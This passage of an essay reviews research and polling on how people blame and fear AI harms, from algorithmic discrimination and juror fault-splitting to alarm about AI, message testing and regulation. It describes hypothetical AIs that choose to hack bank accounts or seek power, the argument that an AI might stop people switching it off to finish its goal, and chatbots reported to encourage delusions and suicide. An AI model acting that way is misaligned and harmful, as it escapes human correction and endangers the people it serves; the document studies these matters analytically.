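One of the same researchers also found the reverse, in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022). In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way. The work was a poster at a psychology convention, and no full paper seems to have followed. The abstract doesn't describe the stories, give the size of the difference or mention outrage, so it is hard to tell why the result differs. Still, it suggests that the perception behind the outrage deficit may depend on details of the story.

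Results also vary for accidents, which resemble diffuse AI risk more than sexism does. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on self-driving cars in which one study found that people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made a mistake, while another found that they blamed automated drivers more. People suspect malice when a human recruiter rejects women, so an algorithm that does the same seems innocent by comparison. Human drivers rarely crash on purpose, so an automated driver may not benefit from being compared with them.

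The evidence on prices is also mixed. Duani, Barasch and Morwitz asked more than 350 people to imagine buying insurance from a company that charged different prices according to age, gender and social class. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination*, participants thought this fairer, and were more willing to buy, if an algorithm rather than a sales manager set the prices. Barasch explains that people feel less judged by an algorithm and see its prices as "just math, not personal". But using an algorithm made no such difference when prices depended on time and demand rather than on who the customer was, or when the company charged poorer customers less.

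The public can also react angrily when a company blames its software. In 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him 20 times as much credit as his wife, although her credit score was higher. He said a customer service representative told her it was "just the algorithm". Others reported similar experiences and accused Apple of sexism, though New York's financial regulator later found that Apple's partner bank had not discriminated by sex.

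*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment that tested reactions more strictly than a questionnaire would, by letting participants sacrifice some of their pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human affected how responsible those people seemed, but not how heavily participants punished them. A person always made the final decision, so the result applies more to someone who uses an AI to deflect blame than to an AI that acts alone.

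### Those who suffer the harm

Bigman and colleagues' participants mostly judged harm to other people. In the large British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but the difference among women was smaller and fell just short of significance. This matters for a harm that affects a whole society, because few people would be bystanders.

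Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, studied people from groups that suffer discrimination. In one experiment, 366 African Americans read about a hospital chain that used facial recognition to control doctors' access to its buildings, and whose system had made mistakes. When the system worked worse for Black doctors, participants were less willing to recommend the hospitals if they read that it had been trained on unrepresentative data (3.24 out of 7) than if they didn't (4.04). Unrepresentative data sounds more like an oversight than deliberate harm, yet reading about it made the reaction worse. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti think this is because people see human-like stereotyping in such an algorithm. They did not test reactions to a human who made the same mistakes, so their results cannot show whether the outrage deficit disappears among victims.

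The clearest case of mass anger at an algorithm comes from Britain. In 2020 the pandemic prevented school leavers from sitting their exams, and an algorithm adjusted the grades their teachers had proposed. It tended to lower grades at state schools, while private school students were more likely to see theirs rise. Students protested for days against class discrimination, and *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) takes its title from one of their slogans. The government abandoned the adjusted grades within a week. Nobody had intended to punish poorer students, and the protesters could be angry without believing that anyone had. But they had a government to blame and grades that might lose them a university place.

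People who feel less threatened are not necessarily less willing to protest. In *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) had 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States each read one of three invented news reports. The reports were about AI systems that discriminate against women, human experts or officials who do so, or an unrelated subject. In both countries, people saw the AI systems as less of a threat to women than the humans (an average of 4.52 versus 5.56 out of 7 in Türkiye). But neither report on discrimination changed how willing people were to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment.

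Participants therefore found discrimination more threatening when a human was responsible, but they were no more willing to act against it. One news report may be too little to change people's willingness to act, and many participants were already very willing, with Turkish women averaging 5.96 out of 7. The reports may also not have made people angry. Akay and colleagues did not measure outrage, so they cannot rule out that a more upsetting story would have moved people to act.

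### Chatbots and AI agents

Unlike a CV sorter, which does one narrow job, newer AI agents can choose how to carry out a request, which gives people more reason to treat them as culprits. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI that steals money by hacking into bank accounts, and varied how much the AI decided for itself.

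| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI (0–100) | Blame for the user (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user tells it to make money, and it chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| It decides to seek power, and chooses hacking as a means | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the crime itself, but no more when it also had its own ambition for power. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose hacking, blame for the person averaged 94 out of 100. People blame a human more than a machine that makes the same choice, but they still blamed the machine substantially, at 74.

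They also added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company discovered during safety tests that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of its competitors. Participants gave the company about 78 out of 100 for blame, and judged a company that had skipped the tests about as harshly. They did not seem to find competition much of an excuse, though it supposedly leaves diffuse AI risk without a culprit. However, the story involved one crime and one developer, and participants might have been more lenient if every company in the industry had behaved the same way.

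Participants in these experiments could blame everyone heavily because they rated each party separately. Juries often have to divide the fault so that the shares add up to 100 per cent, so blaming the AI can reduce someone else's share. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, such as a voice-cloning scam or an AI that deletes a firm's data. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI itself. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the lost data and would not separately blame the company behind it.

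The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror in a case about a leaked manuscript had first given the AI 15 per cent of the fault. The table compares the juror's second answer with two ways of reassigning that share.

| Party | First answer | If the company takes the AI's share | If everyone's share grows in proportion | Second answer |
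|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 10% | 11.8% | 25% |
| Company | 40% | 55% | 47.1% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 35% | 41.2% | 45% |
| AI | 15% | – | – | – |

The victim and the user ended up with more blame than at first, and the company with less. This juror's answer is extreme, but in 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed an AI, the company took on less than the AI's whole share. By the stricter standard, which counts only blame beyond a proportional increase, the victim or user took on more blame in 27 per cent.

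A harm can therefore have culprits in the public's eyes and still put little pressure on the companies best placed to prevent it.

### From one unfair company to a whole society

These experiments test the psychology behind the argument more directly than anything in the climate literature, but the wrongs they describe are very different from gradual disempowerment. In the AeonTech story, the discrimination has already happened, an audit has found its cause, and everyone can tell who lost out. Customers of the ten automated insurers would have no such audit. They might never suspect that a program had lengthened their claim forms, and people cannot be outraged about something they have not noticed, whoever is responsible.

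The size of the outrage deficit does not carry over to diffuse AI risk either, because it measures how much less outrage people feel at an algorithm than at a human who does the same thing. A sexist algorithm can be compared with a sexist recruiter, but no human could do what thousands of AI systems might do to an economy. Outrage at the algorithm in Study 2 was still 61 out of 100, and a reaction that strong to diffuse AI risk would not be weak.

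Prejudice also matters more in discrimination than in most other harms. People often call a hiring decision sexist because of the motive they see behind it, so an algorithm's decision can seem like an honest mistake because the algorithm has no motive. Someone who loses a job to software can recognize the harm without seeing a motive. If they look for one, they are more likely to find greed in the company than malice in the software, and people blamed Knobe's chairman for harm he caused out of greed.

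The scale of algorithmic harm could increase or reduce outrage. Bigman and colleagues point out that an algorithm can treat thousands of applicants unfairly, while one recruiter could reach only hundreds. This might make the algorithm's unfairness more outrageous, but their stories did not vary the number of victims. The British exam grades affected students across the country, and the anger was intense. But those students all received their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. If people lost influence slowly, they would have no particular date on which to protest and no record of what they should have had.

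## How alarmed people are about AI, and about which dangers

If the argument from climate change is right, people will respond weakly to diffuse AI risk. Most opinion polls cover AI in general, so they can't test this prediction directly, but they show how much alarm there already is and what kind. Americans seem at least as worried about AI as about the climate, and they give both a low priority.

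### A worried public

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

People also worry about the worst outcomes. In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 38 per cent were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes that 73 per cent of Americans believe this risk exists. That is a fair reading, but "could potentially" covers even unlikely threats, and someone who thought the chance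 was only 2 per cent might still be very concerned, given what is at stake.

Roser compares five surveys to see how much the wording matters. He leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can give badly distorted results. When Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 per cent said harm and 34 per cent said good. The Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, and 37 per cent said they were equally concerned and excited, while 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited. Few people are strongly enthusiastic. In an Ipsos survey, 2 per cent called AI extremely good for society and 17 per cent extremely bad.

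According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It was 52 per cent again in 2026, although AI had become far more capable. But Pew's question may miss growing alarm, because someone who was already more concerned than excited has no stronger answer to give. In another survey, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good recently rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

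AI divides the parties less than climate change does. In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap is wider on some other questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling the risks very serious. The party gap over the cause of global warming was once about this size, so the gap on AI could grow.

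Neither party has yet won the public's confidence on AI. Thirty-nine per cent of adults told AP-NORC they trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 per cent agreed with neither party's AI policies. Party loyalty may have done much to weaken the American response to climate change, but it is not yet as much of an obstacle to AI policy.

### Where AI ranks among other problems

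How high people rank AI depends heavily on how many problems they can choose. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll that let people name several issues as among the most important for their vote, 35 per cent included AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). The other figures in the table come from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) and Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

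| What people could name | Who answered in 2026 | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| Several issues important to their vote | 1,119 adults, October | 35% |
| Their two top issues | 3,008 registered voters, May to June | 6% |
| One top priority for Congress | 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts, May | 1% |
| The country's most important problem, in their own words | Adults, September | 1% (technology in general) |

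Even the 35 per cent is well below the 85 per cent who named the economy and the 64 per cent who named the war with Iran. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that on election day in November, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for everything else. Before the election, 6 per cent of the senior congressional staff surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues, while 93 per cent expected inflation to be.

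The low ranking fits the prediction of a weak response, but it is poor evidence that the lack of a culprit is the reason. Terrorism has obvious culprits, yet only 1 per cent named it in the Gallup poll, the same share as named the environment or climate change. The largest group, 30 per cent, named the government or poor leadership. These people have someone to blame, though few of them would say that politicians set out to harm the country.

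Jain's poll, for the magazine *The Argument*, allows a closer look at how worry relates to priority. Twenty-seven per cent of voters thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 per cent both thought so and left AI out of their top two issues. So only about 2 per cent of all voters expected extinction and also ranked AI near the top. Among those who expected extinction, that is

2 / 27 ≈ 7%,

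compared with 6 per cent of all voters. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 per cent. Even so, expecting AI to end humanity seems to make surprisingly little difference to whether a voter treats it as a leading issue.

The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter who can name only two issues may choose rent and medical bills and still care about a third. Some people may also have answered the extinction question without much thought. Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their lives, after which opinion can move quickly. His example is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected a right to abortion. Polls had long shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned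 it.

AI ranked low in Europe too. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people per country in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, people considered AI a less important problem than war, mental health, unemployment or climate change, which Gilbert presents as a neglected threat.

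### Jobs, children and extinction

None of these polls asks separately about AI takeover, misuse by criminals or governments, and a gradual loss of human influence, so none of them can test premise 4. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But that question doesn't distinguish losing control to a hostile machine from losing it to companies that slowly stop consulting people.

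About as many people want the government to protect workers. Job loss is the most familiar AI danger that resembles diffuse risk, since each employer wants lower costs but none wants mass unemployment. Seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He can fear for his job without thinking that anyone wants to harm him. But if he lost it, he could blame the employer who bought the trucks, whereas people who slowly lost political influence might have no one to blame.

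A 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll comes closer to comparing intended with unintended harm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that 77 per cent of Americans worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, 71 per cent that it would permanently put too many people out of work, and two-thirds that AI companions would replace human relationships. The differences are modest, even though the political chaos would be deliberate and the other two harms mostly unintended. They may also have nothing to do with intent, because the three dangers differ in who would suffer and how soon.

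The same paper describes a test of which messages would make people act. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and participants picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could call every message important.

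Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children came close behind and were the most consistent, since all three worked well. Those about weapons did moderately well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk scored lowest, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message lowered the average for mental health. In it, a speaker said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real.

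People responded most to dangers that could affect their own income or family. If the lack of an enemy were the main obstacle to alarm, they should have responded more to weapons of mass destruction than to job losses, because a terrorist intends harm and an employer who automates a warehouse is trying to save money. The result fits Gilbert's point about distance better than his point about intent. It does not show whether people react differently to a takeover than to a gradual loss of control, however, because the paper describes existential risk sometimes as a takeover and sometimes as a "diffuse" and long-term threat.

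Four campaigners wrote the paper, two of them from the Seismic Foundation, to find messages that would mobilise the public. They argue at length that warnings of extinction don't work before they present the test, which they call a validation of that view. But they believe that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious wish to see those warnings fail. A more serious limitation is that the test measured only which messages people preferred. Even the winning message may have moved few people to sign a petition or call a politician. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

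News about individual victims seems to have had a stronger effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. His case had a young victim, grieving parents and a company to hold responsible, and we can't tell which of these drew people's attention. But it does show that people can pay attention to an AI harm that nobody intended.

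An experiment could separate these influences. All participants would read the same prediction, that people will lose most of their say over the economy by 2040. Some would read that an AI system plans this, some that a group of executives does, and some that it results from thousands of ordinary business decisions. If intent matters as Gilbert thinks, those who read about business decisions should be clearly less afraid. Bigman and colleagues came closest to this when they described a hiring program as either humanlike or a tool, but they measured outrage rather than fear, and the description did not change how outraged people were.

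### The case for too much alarm

Agar and Vilaça predict the opposite, that people will worry too much about AI. They say worry about a threat can grow for intrinsic reasons, meaning new evidence, such as a report that the climate is changing faster than scientists had thought. It can also grow for extrinsic reasons, which provide no evidence, such as a film with appealing actors. They accept that ChatGPT gave people an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligent AI, but they suspect that films such as *Terminator* have added a good deal of extrinsic worry.

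They draw a parallel with conservation, where the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered. Cancer likewise frightens people more than other fatal diseases do. They argue that threats and animals that capture the imagination get more than their share of concern.

Gilbert's theory strengthens their case, because an AI that seized power would be much like the brutal dictator in his article. People also talk every day with chatbots that reply in the first person, so they have some experience of software that seems to want things. If perceived intent drives alarm, an AI takeover should frighten people more than almost any other danger. The public might then think of a hostile machine even when researchers warn about slow, unintended harm from AI. Premise 4 would fail, because people would see intent where there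 is none.

The polls support only part of this. Concern about human survival is widespread, but existential risk came last in the message test, and voters who expect extinction do not rank AI much higher than other voters do. Both results would be surprising if a machine enemy were so gripping. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* even suggests that films have the opposite effect, because they leave audiences thinking that AI takeover belongs with superhero villains and not in serious politics. A vivid enemy may make a danger both more frightening and less believable. Neither paper measures how films affect people's fears.

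Agar and Vilaça also have trouble showing that people worry "too much", because they decline to estimate how likely a dangerous superintelligence is, and without an estimate nobody can say how much worry would be right. In early 2025, they could describe AI as something that wrote student essays and argue that Skynet would be a radical departure from it. By autumn 2026, Ortutay and Sanders report, even leaders of companies developing the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Those leaders could be wrong or have commercial motives, but their warnings are a reason for concern that does not come from Hollywood.

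In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the fear of a robot uprising is misplaced. He defines intelligence as the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and says it does not bring any particular goal with it. Humans are both intelligent and eager to dominate because they evolved in competition with one another. In his view, people who fear an uprising wrongly assume that intelligent machines would also want to dominate.

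Researchers who worry about takeover reply that an AI could try to take over without any wish to dominate. Suppose an AI's only goal is to finish a long calculation. If people switch it off, it can't finish, so it has a reason to stop them. Whether real systems would reason this way depends on how they are built, and Pinker thinks sensible engineers would build in safeguards.

But Pinker's argument also gives a reason to expect public alarm. If people naturally read human motives into machines, AI takeover will look intended to them even if he is right that machines have no such motives.

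### Whether worry about AI displaces other worries

Agar and Vilaça's conclusion that fear of AI harms the climate cause depends on Elke Weber's idea of a finite pool of worry, in which a new fear reduces worry about older ones. They accept that fear of AI would not have this effect if people could worry more in total.

American polls suggest that people's total worry can grow. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points in 2023 and has stayed high since. Yet worry about global warming was still close to its record in March 2026. This is only a rough test, because climate worry might have risen further without AI, but there is no sign that concern about AI has displaced much of it.

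The covid-19 pandemic provided a better one, since it suddenly gave nearly everyone something new to fear. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) compared British opinion before the pandemic with opinion in its first months and found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), a group that included Weber, distinguished worry from attention. Attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but greater worry about one was not associated with less worry about the other.

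An issue can fall in the rankings while people stay just as worried about it. Suppose 100 voters each name one top issue and ten name the climate. If five of those ten switch to AI, the climate loses half its support in the poll, even if all ten are as worried about it as before. News coverage and parliamentary time are limited in a similar way, so a committee that spends an hour on AI has one hour less for emissions. Agar and Vilaça's concern is therefore more plausible for salience and political action than for worry.

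Some researchers fear that talk of extinction similarly distracts people from the discrimination or disinformation that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms or about benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the warnings of catastrophe increased fear of catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants remained more worried about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs than about catastrophe.

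These large experiments are strong evidence against the idea that headlines about one danger reduce worry about another. They could not show what happens over years, when newspapers and legislators have to choose which danger to discuss. They also compared two kinds of AI risk, so they are only indirect evidence about whether concern about AI reduces worry about the climate.

The ranking in these experiments matches the one in the message test, though neither was about intent. Biased software tends to cause less outrage than a biased person, but it still worried participants more than an AI catastrophe did. In surveys, at least, people seem to worry more about present harm than about a future enemy.

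### Lawsuits, bills and lobbying

So far, political and legal action on AI has needed a target, but not one that meant harm. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight American state attorneys general had sued OpenAI that month, after Florida sued in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry and it wants to work with the states on policy.

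The states' central charge against OpenAI is that it misled people about a danger, and they do not need to show that it wanted anyone to come to harm. The main charge against the oil companies is the same. The similarity suggests that campaigners and prosecutors can find a culprit for an unintended harm when they can link a particular product from a known company to a named victim. A court would have much less basis for assigning blame if influence shifted slowly from people to software.

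Members of Congress have also proposed three major bills on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so victims could hold a developer legally responsible even if it had meant no harm.

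These proposals would work better against takeover and misuse than against diffuse risk. In the example of the ten insurers, a regulator could test each company's model and find none of them dangerous, yet people could still lose control of the market. One provision of the SAFE AI Act might help more, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A limit that applied to every developer would ease the competitive pressure on each of them, regardless of who was to blame.

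Public support for such rules is broad. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that EconoTimes reports, 86 per cent of adults supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But most of these people rank other issues higher, and politicians may face few consequences for ignoring them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that when the public gives an issue low priority, officials and organised interests mostly decide what happens. It points to new super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums) that aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. President Trump has also resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

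This resembles the political explanation of the climate response much more than the psychological one. Companies have money at stake, each country fears that its rivals will press ahead, and voters support regulation but don't insist on it. Some voters have found people to blame. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the president was letting AI companies "do whatever they want". She is angry about a decision not to regulate, and she can blame him for it whether or not anyone intends the harm that follows.

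The strongest local opposition is to data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. Seventy-two per cent of adults in the Quinnipiac poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 30 per cent of registered voters told Gallup that data centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress. A data centre has an owner and a location, and residents can try to stop it at a planning meeting. But many may care more about noise or electricity bills than about AI. If they win, the company can build in another town and run the software from there.
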